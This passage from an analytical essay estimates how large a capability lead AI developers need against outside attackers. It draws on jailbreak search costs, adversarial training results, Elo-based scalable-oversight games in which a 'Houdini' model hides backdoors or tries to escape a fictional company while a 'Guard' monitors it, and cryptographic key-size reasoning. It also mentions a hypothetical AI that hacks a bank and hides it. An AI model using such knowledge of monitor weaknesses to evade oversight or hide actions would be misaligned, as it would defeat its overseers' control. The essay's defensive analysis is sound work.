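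Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. His argument shows what a proof would have to establish but does not prove it.

### From two minutes to 30 quadrillion years

Christiano also tried to estimate the complexity of the simplest attack on an unaided human, picturing a thoughtful AI researcher who has been briefed on every known danger. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of numbers like 10³⁰. He did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

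He thought people could test the lower figure. Someone working full time who tries a question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to try 10⁸. But he suspected that people who make some effort to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would cut the time to between five years and less than three weeks.

A computer that can try a million questions a second is much faster:

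| Random questions | Complexity of a question this rare | Time at a million tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 27 bits | Under 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 50 bits | 32 years |
| 10²⁰ | 66 bits | 3 million years |
| 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

Christiano's range runs from a person a machine could break almost immediately to one no machine could break by random search. A thousand computers, each trying about a million questions per second, would get through 10¹⁵ questions in 12 days.

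Even a figure of 10³⁰ gives little assurance of security if the attacker does not search at random. Suppose an attack consists of 20 choices with ten options each. Trying all 10²⁰ combinations blindly would take millions of years. But if the target's reactions show whether each choice is right, the attacker can settle the choices one at a time, in at most 200 tries. Christiano's k measures how unlikely an attack is to come up by chance, which can be very different from how hard the attack is to find.

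An experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, shows how much faster deliberate attackers can find a system's failures than random checking would. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. It missed two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary test passages. At 30 seconds per passage, a person checking passages at random would need about 400 hours to find one miss. Contractors who set out to fool the classifier needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

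Searching at a million tries a second requires an offline copy of the target. A developer who controls access can limit the number of queries, notice failed attacks and ban accounts. At one query a second, 10⁸ tries take more than three years. If the target is a human judge, the attacker needs an AI that imitates the judge, since no person can answer a million questions a second.

Some attacks that work on an imitation will fail on the real target because the imitation has flaws of its own, but others will succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small stand-in model and tried them on a different model, where the attacks worked for 15% of harmful test requests. Any attack that works on a stolen copy, however, will work on the original, so security against equally capable attackers still depends partly on keeping the weights secret.

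### Why splitting questions may not work

Some arguments might remain more convincing than they deserve to be, however finely the task of judging them is split. Christiano worried about such arguments and proposed judging them indirectly, by asking separate copies whether each step follows from the one before. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces the copies and still seems convincing when they review how they reached that verdict, and at every further level of review. More rounds of review could not make the system harder to attack than such an argument is to find.

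Christiano could not think of a plausible example of such an argument, and he was not sure it would count as an attack, since people would accept it even after careful reflection. That may be reasonable in philosophy, but it is not enough for a safety argument, because if an outsider uses one to get a dangerous model released, the harm is the same however carefully the judges reflected.

Security amplification removes weaknesses that came from people, but training can add others. At the end of each round, a new model learns to imitate the group, and in learning it can develop weaknesses that no person has, like KataGo's blind spots. Christiano acknowledged that developers would have to deal with such flaws separately.

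In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that if the imitation is inexact, its safety guarantees would disappear quickly against a smart adversary. He also argued that a group of well-intentioned agents need not be well-intentioned as a whole, because it may do things that none of its members understands. A group smarter than its members might even learn to manipulate them. In replies published with the text, Christiano accepted these as legitimate difficulties but did not think they were hopeless.

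Splitting tasks also destroys some abilities. A translator relies on knowledge of French that they cannot put into words, and much of it is useless to someone who sees only one word of a sentence. Christiano proposed splitting tasks anyway and accepting the loss. The resulting overseer could answer only the billion or so most common questions and would have to look up everything else. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

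Dai replied that the loss would extend to corrigibility. To be helpful without taking over, an assistant has to understand ambiguous requests, build a picture of the user and weigh the user's wishes against their values. People do this with knowledge they cannot fully explain, so an overseer who sees only fragments would take everything too literally. Learning the missing skills from other people raises the same dilemma, because large pieces of input may corrupt the teacher and small ones leave out what the system needs to learn. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

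Christiano thought this objection was reasonable but not decisive. Dai had described an AI that is asked to make money and hacks a bank without realizing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his sense, an AI is incorrigible if it hides the hack so that nobody can correct it. He hoped that a system could start out corrigible and become more competent with each round. Dai later acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

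The distinction answers part of Dai's objection, but it offers little protection against outsiders, because an attacker does not need the system to resist correction. An attacker can exploit an overseer that misreads ambiguous requests, even if the overseer reports honestly on everything it does.

### Attempts so far

Nobody appears to have demonstrated security amplification in practice. A commenter who later searched the forum where Christiano published the idea found one passing mention of it in three years. Narrow agents like the ones Dongol analyzed need no capability lead to prevent the leaks that the proofs cover. Developers cannot yet assume that no lead is needed for a system that has to judge arguments or requests.

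Researchers have since built systems that split up their input, mostly for reasons other than security. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) aimed to increase capability. It had models break long texts into pieces and call themselves on each piece, which let them handle inputs more than ten times longer than they could otherwise read. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) is closer to Christiano's idea. Its detector cuts a message into chunks, screens each one and combines the evidence, and it performed well against one known style of automated jailbreak. But it splits the message only once, and Christiano's proposal needs the difficulty to keep multiplying over many rounds.

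Giving a model more time to think is another way to get a slower, more secure system out of a faster one. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving a math problem while ignoring an attacker's text, longer thinking often drove the attacker's success rate toward zero. This did not happen with harmful requests, because attackers found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Dai had expected this kind of difficulty when he said people cannot fully define a security breach.

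The benefit also depends on how secure the model is to begin with. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, attacked models that describe images and told them to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made a model with extensive adversarial training much harder to attack. The attacker's search still succeeded within 300 steps against an ordinary model given the same instruction. This fits Christiano's view that amplification needs a fairly secure starting point. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer thinking makes models less robust if attackers can see the reasoning.

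Redwood's experiment, which used adversarial training rather than splitting, gives the clearest measurement of a single multiplication of attack time. Ziegler and colleagues found that training on the attacks they had collected raised the time needed to fool the classifier from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. Attack time with the tool would have to double about 21 more times to reach a century. The classifier had trained on attacks made with the same tool, so the extra 13 minutes may not apply to an attacker who searches in a different way.

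## How does the chance of a successful attack change with the capability gap?

Redwood's experiment measured how much longer attacks took after adversarial training. A developer who relies on a capability lead similarly needs to measure how much less often attacks succeed when the defender's AI is better than the attacker's by a given amount.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the defender's rating is D points above the attacker's, the defender wins with probability

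P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time. A lead of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so the weaker player's chance shrinks but never reaches zero.

The website Arena (2026) rates 427 AI models in this way, using more than 9 million votes on which model is better at everyday chat. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1,458, so the formula predicts that voters would prefer Google's model about 60% of the time. Several openly licensed models had about 1,440, less than 90 points behind the leader. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, had 1,305, which is 222 points behind. A 400-point gap is therefore very large by current standards. However, people voting on casual conversations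 may not notice differences that would matter in an attack.

### Overseers weaker than the AI they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to estimate how often a weaker AI can successfully supervise a stronger one. They call the supervisor the Guard and the AI trying to defeat it the Houdini. They measured each model's general ability by its Arena rating. For each game they studied, they gave each model two more ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on its results against the other models.

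To link general ability to skill at a particular game, they assumed a line with two flat ends:

- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Here g is general ability and E is skill at the game. Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, extra ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. If α is 2, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points at the game.

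Engels and colleagues checked this by having models write programs to play a simple counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' ratings were flat at low levels of general ability, then rose with it, and leveled off once the models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern well.

The flat ends matter for safety arguments because a defender on one of them could slightly increase its lead in general ability without becoming any harder to beat.

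### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four games that resemble real oversight problems:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers, the Guards, try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** The debaters are Houdinis, and the judge is a Guard who cannot see the source material.
- **Backdoor Code:** A Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and a Guard inspects the code.
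- **Wargames:** A Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company over five simulated months while a Guard tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

| Game | Effect of general ability on Houdinis | Effect of general ability on Guards | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Almost none | Improves them | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves them | Improves them more | 13.5% |
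| Backdoor Code | Improves them a lot | Improves them slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Almost none | Improves them | 9.4% |

A judge 400 points behind the debaters would be right an estimated 51.7% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. That high baseline makes debate look by far the safest.

All four percentages are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no Guard faced a Houdini more than 274 points ahead of it. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often, but Guards caught these just as often as they caught working backdoors from less capable Houdinis.

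The estimates also assume that the developer uses the best number of oversight steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model helps to align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini in 10 games out of 11, and α is 1 for both. Against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability, the Guard wins half the time. One intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, and the Guard wins each with a probability of 76%. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 58%. Three steps would reduce it to 56%, because there are more chances to fail.

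### Do these results apply to outsiders?

Engels and colleagues studied overseers and the systems they oversee, so applying their results to outside adversaries is an inference, and it is weak in several places.

First, a developer cannot use nested oversight on an outsider's AI because it does not control how anyone trains the intermediate versions, so it has to face the attacker in a single step. If the same fitted lines apply, a defender 400 points behind would do no better than the percentages in the table, and might do worse.

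Outsiders can also try many times. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing power, finds that making ten times as many independent attempts is equivalent to gaining exactly 400 Elo points. If one side makes ten attempts at a task and the other makes one, all equally likely to be the best, the first side will have the best attempt 10 times in 11, which is the win rate expected from a 400-point lead. Similarly, an attacker who is 400 points behind and needs only one success has a 9% chance of winning a single contest but a 61% chance of winning at least one of ten independent contests. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an attack that has failed once may keep failing for the same reason, but a lead that seems large enough for one attempt can still be too small for a thousand.

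Finally, the Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to play a role. A real attacker could train a model specifically for the attack, as FAR.AI's researchers did to beat KataGo.

Direct evidence on attackers supports the idea that the gap matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) compared more than 600 attacker–target pairs and found that success follows an S-curve in the capability gap, dropping sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, although four early models resisted attacks better than the curve predicts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models with better scores on another cybersecurity test tended to be more successful attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 frontier model.

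These findings seem to conflict with AISI's, in which capability explained little of the variation in robustness. The likely reason is that these findings show a more capable attacker doing better against a given target, whereas AISI compared targets, which differ greatly in how well their developers protect them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the newest of three models was the easiest to attack, with 8.19% of attempts succeeding, compared with 5.76% and 2.72% for the other two.

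It is also unclear whether the chance of a successful attack depends on the gap or just on the defender's own ability. In Debate and Wargames, Houdinis hardly improved with general ability, so a Guard's chances depended mainly on how good the Guard was. Wang's experiments with judge models suggested the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews measurements of this kind, reports that oversight success falls as the gap grows. But it also cites a study of models that learn to exploit the reward model scoring them, in which the damage depended on the size of the reward model and only weakly on the size of the model being trained. If the defender's own ability matters more than the gap, a developer should worry less about rivals catching up in general ability and more about whether its overseers are good enough at their particular job.

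### Spending on attack and defense

A defender can also respond to a capable attacker by using more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the computation attackers use to search for successful inputs with the computation defenders use for adversarial training. Most of its experiments used classifiers, such as spam filters, built from models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

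On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of the attacks used in training from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But at every model size, when the defender doubled the resources it put into training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate.

This adds up over many doublings. If the resources an attacker needs grow with the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses 100 times more forces the attacker to use only ten times more. The defender only has to train once, though, while the attackers in this study had to use resources again for every input they attacked.

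The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues concluded that if the trend continued, sufficiently large models with adversarial training would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates a long way from models far smaller than today's frontier models. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that larger models are not consistently more robust, while more attack compute predictably raises the success rate. In Howe and colleagues' study, adversarial training also did not reliably protect any model against attacks very different in form from those used in training. This is a serious limitation because outside adversaries choose the form of their attacks.

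The defender can instead spend computing power while the model is in use, by letting it think for longer. Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules at five settings for thinking time, without telling them which setting was on. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other settings, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

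Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs helps a safety argument only modestly. A person can make 12 more attempts in an afternoon, and an AI can make them much faster, while the developer has to pay for longer thinking on every request, including those from honest users. Still, a defender can get this protection without having a better model than the attacker. Wu and Xiang found that longer thinking also protects smaller open models, as long as their reasoning stays hidden, and McDonald and colleagues found that model size does not explain how much a model benefits.

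### Matches between equally capable AIs

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attackers against equally capable defenders, the condition under which Christiano wanted systems to be secure. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a hacking competition platform. In each match, two teams had computers with the same security flaws, and each team used one AI agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

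Balassone and colleagues concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage when both sides use AI. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But some defenders disrupted the services they were supposed to protect. In 23.9% of cases, the defender fixed a flaw and kept everything running, and in 15.2% it did so without the attacker getting in at any point. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

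The evidence for near-parity is thin. With only 46 team results, even the strictest comparison is consistent with a true difference of almost 30 percentage points in the attackers' favor. The two rates also measure separate outcomes, so a failed attack did not always count as a complete defense. Attackers failed to get in 33 times out of 46, but only seven of those cases counted as complete defenses, because in the rest the defender had fixed nothing or had interrupted a service. Many attackers seem to have failed because they lacked time or skill.

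The conditions were also unusual. Fifteen minutes is a short time for an attack with several stages, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The defenders had full control of their machines from the start and could change them immediately, unlike organizations that patch slowly, such as hospitals. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

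*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, gives a better idea of how much a defender's capability matters. It tested AI attackers on simulated networks of up to 30 computers. The attackers achieved between 41% and 100% of their goals without a defender, and between 0% and 55% against AI defenders.

The researchers also replaced the frontier defender, Claude Opus 4.6, with a smaller model, alias2-mini. On one set of networks, alias2-mini captured no targets as an attacker but defended as well as Opus. It also matched Opus on a simulated military network that was already well secured, where the attacker took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when either model defended it. But on a business network, alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 computers, the same as with no defender, even though it detected the intruder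 ten times sooner than Opus did. It failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. Opus reduced losses there by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

### Is there a safe gap?

None of these measurements shows a gap beyond which attacks stop working. An extra point of lead reduces the risk most when the two sides are about equally likely to win, and less as the lead grows. Any threshold therefore depends on how many failures a developer is willing to accept. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Under the Elo formula, a defender needs a lead of 1,600 points at the task in question to lose only one contest in 10,000. That is almost six times the range of general ability in their study, although a steep α would reduce the general lead required.

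The lead a defender needs also depends on the task. A weaker defender can manage routine work, such as closing known flaws on a small network, but a lead helps more when the defender has to respond to an intruder's decisions. On some tasks, a larger lead may not help at all. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a check that a 20-line program can perform perfectly. On average they fell 39 points short of the best possible accuracy, and the more capable models did no better, though a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow helped more than greater capability did, raising their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

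Nobody appears to have repeated the four oversight games with 2026 models. The strongest player in them was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the S-curve for attackers also comes from models from 2025 or earlier. The newer studies cover only a few targets each, so they cannot show whether the curve has the same shape for current frontier models. It is also unknown whether α stays constant for those models. If defenders reach the flat top of the line on some tasks before attackers do, further general progress will help only the attackers on those tasks.

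## How can the required lead be calculated?

No capability lead makes attacks impossible, so a developer who relies on one must work out how large it has to be to keep the risk acceptable. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for decades, because they must protect secrets today against computers that do not exist yet. They measure their margin in years or in attack effort. A 2025 safety case for AI instead forecasts risk only over the time a repair would take.

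### A margin in time

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the encryption that sets up most secure connections on the internet. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. For this reason, Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, urged organizations with long-term secrets to switch to quantum-resistant encryption especially early. Under the rule known as Mosca's inequality, an organization is too late if

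x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch takes, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its encryption. A record sent on the last day of the changeover must stay secret until year 25. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 15, an eavesdropper who saved that record can read it ten years too early.

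In the AI version, x is the exposure period, y is the time the developer needs to notice a weakness and replace the protection, and z is the time until outside adversaries have AI that can defeat it. The required lead is x + y, and the available lead is z. Adversaries can also record now and attack later in this setting. Someone who copies a developer's monitoring code today and finds no flaws in it can try again with every new model.

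The exposure period can be left out of the calculation if a repair completely undoes the exposure. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies this version of the rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. It compares the time until a quantum computer arrives with the delay before migration starts plus the time migration takes. In its model, a migration that begins in 2026 ends between 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer arrives, even on the early date of 2035. Migration finished too late only when the computer arrived early and the start was delayed until about 2033. An AI developer can likewise lose more time deciding to act than doing the engineering.

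The assistant from the first section is a case of this kind. Its developer tests it every three months and can repair it within one month, so the required lead is four months. The available lead is six months.

A single system can pass this check for one protection and fail it for another. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a planning method for corporate networks, therefore calculates x + y − z separately for secrets and for authentication, the means by which computers prove their identity. A positive result means the protection will fail too early. For the assistant's safeguards, the result is −2 months. If the same company has a secret that must last three years and would need four months to protect it better, the result is 36 + 4 − 6 = 34 months.

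### A margin in attack effort

Cryptographers can also choose protection strong enough that the exact date matters less. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) gave the first systematic method for choosing an encryption key length that will stay safe until a given year. The method needs four inputs: how long the information needs protection, how difficult an attack must be to count as infeasible, how fast attackers' computing power grows, and how fast mathematicians find better attacks.

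For the second input, Lenstra and Verheul used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. They assumed that businesses could safely trust it until 1982. Breaking it takes about 500,000 Mips Years, where one Mips Year is a year of work by a particular computer of the late 1970s. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The effort that is still infeasible in year Y is then

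500,000 × 2^((Y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((Y − 1982)/10) Mips Years

This grows about 200-fold every decade. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a cipher that attackers can break only by trying every key needs about

56 + 0.77 × (Y − 1982) bits

For 2026, this gives 90 bits. The defender can easily use far more bits than that. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) includes an estimate that put the cost of breaking a modern 128-bit cipher with rented cloud computers at 10²⁵ dollars in 2018.

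The same reasoning can turn attack effort into months for an AI system. If an attack costs C today, its cost halves every h months and the attacker has a budget of B, the protection lasts for

h × log₂(C / B) months

FAR.AI gave $14,000 as the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models. That cost would have to halve 3.8 times before an amateur with $1,000 could afford it, which would take 15 months if it halved every four months, but less than four months if it halved every month. A novice with $30,000 already has more than the minimum, so there is no proven margin against them even today.

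The weak point of this calculation is h, which nobody knows. Smart and Thomé explain that choosing a key size requires a stable understanding of the best attack, a good formula for how the computing effort it needs grows with key size, and data from large real attacks. Little of this exists for AI protections. Attackers keep inventing new kinds of jailbreak, so there is no stable best attack. The data are recent snapshots, and the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found no successful attack whose cost they could measure.

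The most serious gap is the lack of a formula for how much harder a given defense makes an attack. A cryptographer can make an attack a thousand times harder by adding ten bits to the key, while an AI developer has no equivalent method. Redwood's adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, but nobody has shown that ten more rounds would double it ten more times.

Cryptographers have also been badly wrong despite their better evidence. In 1978, the inventors of the RSA encryption system estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century. Smart and Thomé report that numbers of this size resisted factoring for barely a decade. MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files, came into wide use after 1991. Researchers broke it in 2004, and soon afterward an ordinary computer could forge some fingerprints within hours. Lenstra and Verheul warned that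 "a single bright idea" could ruin their projections, and they excluded systems where they thought this was likely to happen. AI developers cannot be as selective, because every available safeguard might have flaws of this kind.

Published attacks also lag behind secret ones. Lenstra and Verheul describe how the cryptographer Mike Wiener presented a design at a conference for a million-dollar machine that could break DES in 3.5 hours. Someone there then offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. A developer who estimates an attacker's budget or tools from public cases may underestimate them for the same reason.

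Even the unit of effort is open to dispute. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) shows that the ranking of two standard encryption schemes can depend on how an attacker's computer memory is weighted against computing time. Weighting memory at just 4.5% of time is enough to reverse one ranking. The paper also calculates that the effort needed for the main attack on a newer family of schemes fell by 9.79 bits a year over eight years, or almost 900-fold each year. That is one family in one period, but the change is far faster than the growth in computing power that Lenstra and Verheul projected. AI attackers similarly spend money and expert time and lose accounts to bans, and a safeguard may raise one of these much more than another.

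Lenstra and Verheul handled one disagreement about future attacks by publishing two sets of key sizes, one assuming no mathematical progress and the other assuming that attacks become twice as effective every 18 months. AI developers could similarly state the required lead both with and without a breakthrough. They should also remember that choosing a key size addresses only the strength of the key, while in Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords.

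### Forecasting the risk one repair ahead

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* comes closest to a full calculation for an AI system. In it, Clymer and colleagues imagine an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm without safeguards. Its developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed threshold.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely route to harm. Members of a red team then try to get the requests answered, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the unprotected assistant). This produces a curve for each member relating the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

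Bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer lets members continue and adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A second red team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

To estimate whether this much effort would deter anyone, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The model needs two more estimates from experts. The time-cost curve p(t) gives a novice's chance of success after working for time t. The willingness-to-pay distribution f(t) describes how long different novices will work before they stop.

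Safeguards stretch the time-cost curve. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs E(r) more days to make the same progress:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, suppose 60 answered requests give a novice a 10% chance of success. At three requests a day, getting those answers takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 80 days, the novice reaches a 10% chance only on day 100, and by then many novices will have given up.

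The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success across all novices. The developer calculates R once with the safeguarded assistant and once for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, assuming 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success:

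| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10% | $20 million | – |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.15% | $30 million | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2.00% | $400 million | $380 million |

Outsiders' progress can raise or lower the assistant's uplift. AI that is good at finding jailbreaks reduces E(r), so the assistant adds more risk. But AI that can supply the dangerous help itself raises the baseline, which is the chance of success without the assistant. If a rival's unprotected model lifts that chance to 2%, the assistant's uplift falls to nearly zero. The safety case then becomes easier to make, but a developer who reports only the uplift would miss that the expected damage has risen from $20 million to at least $400 million a year.

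Before release, the estimated risk must be below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and it can also look for them online or buy them on black markets. The developer must act if the risk forecast for one month ahead exceeds the threshold, because the safety case assumes a repair takes up to a month. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards, it restricts access to the assistant.

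Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and test it with a simulation. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless while some novices are already partway through their attempts. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. If the repair takes one month, the developer has up to two months to notice the problem.

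This approach avoids predicting when attackers will succeed. The forecast assumes that the safeguards might fail at any moment, and the safety margin comes from the months of work a novice would still have to do afterward. It would not work for a threat that needs only a few days or a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. The three months may also be too optimistic, since the simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak does not encourage more people to try.

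The largest omission is stronger attackers. The red team only has to be more competent than novices with less than $30,000, so its results provide little evidence about a criminal group or a state. The safety case excludes such attackers on the grounds that the assistant can add risk only by helping novices, a premise based on expert judgment about the assistant's abilities. Another premise is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, although an attacker who can steal the weights could do so. These exclusions limit the scope of the safety case and are not test findings, so a developer cannot reuse the one-month figure for a more dangerous model without new evidence.

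### When the arrival date is uncertain

Mosca's inequality gives a yes-or-no answer, which is reasonable only if z is known. Gupta and Rana describe a more general rule, under which an organization should switch once the probability of the attackers' arrival passes a threshold that depends on how much the switch costs and how long the organization's data must stay secret. They describe Mosca's inequality as the special case in which the arrival date is certain.

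They use this to examine a proposed American deadline of 2035 for ending the use of vulnerable encryption. Allowing three years for migration, they put the chance that a quantum computer arrives too early at about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years and about 83% for 30 years. A single deadline therefore leaves some secrets at much greater risk than others, and a single required lead for all of an AI company's protections would do the same.

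The assistant's two months of spare time are also less reassuring once its lead is uncertain. Suppose that the most capable AI becomes able to attack the assistant in a new way, and that outsiders can do the same after a median delay of six months. The delay follows a lognormal distribution, which is often used for durations because they cannot be negative but are sometimes very long. With a spread, σ, of 0.5, the delay has about a two-thirds chance of being between 3.6 and 9.9 months. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, and the real delays would have to be measured.

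The chance that outsiders arrive before the developer has finished a repair that takes t months is

P = Φ( ln(t / 6) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which spreadsheets can calculate. For the assistant, t is four months and P is about 21%. A lead that seemed to leave two months to spare would fail about one time in five. If the company tests every month instead of every three, t falls to two months and P to about 1.4%. To keep the risk below 5%, the company has to finish within about 2.6 months, less than half the median delay.

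If a secret must last three years and the same distribution describes when outsiders will be able to break its protection, the chance of failure is 99.98%. Reducing this to 5% would require a median delay of 82 months, or almost seven years.

Delay also does more harm when secrets are at stake. It doesn't harm a repairable service if the repair is finished before attackers arrive. But if someone is already recording encrypted secrets, each month of delay adds material that no later repair can protect. In *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, Shaw (2026) estimates this loss for registration files in a national identity system, which must stay secret for 50 years. Each year of delay commits about $800,000 of expected future losses from quantum attacks, compared with $10,000 a year from ordinary ones. For bank records kept for five to 15 years, adding the quantum threat did not change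 which data the bank should protect first. Shaw took the inputs from public documents and assumptions, so the contrast is more informative than the dollar amounts.

### Which inputs matter most?

For a repairable service, the result depends on the ratio of the repair time to the median delay, and on how uncertain the delay is:

| Assumed delay | Risk with a 2-month repair | Risk with a 4-month repair | Longest repair time for a 5% risk |
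|---|---|---|---|
| Median 6 months, σ = 0.5 | 1.4% | 21% | 2.6 months |
| Median 12 months, σ = 0.5 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 5.3 months |
| Median 3 months, σ = 0.5 | 21% | 72% | 1.3 months |
| Median 6 months, σ = 0.25 | Under 0.01% | 5.2% | 4.0 months |
| Median 6 months, σ = 1 | 14% | 34% | 1.2 months |

Halving the repair time reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the median delay. The developer controls the repair time, but the delay depends mostly on other people, so faster testing and repair are usually the better way to reduce the risk. Uncertainty about the delay matters almost as much. Raising σ to 1 leaves the median at six months but makes a two-month repair ten times as likely to come too late. To make a safety argument, the developer therefore needs to know the shortest plausible lead, not just the average.

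Estimates of arrival dates can also change quickly. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the average expert estimate of the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years between about 19% and 34%, depending on how one interprets the answers. According to Shaw, the range in the next edition was 28–49%. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani) reports that the 26 experts who answered believed the timeline had accelerated. A safety argument with a comfortable margin under the 2024 estimates might not have had one under the 2025 estimates.

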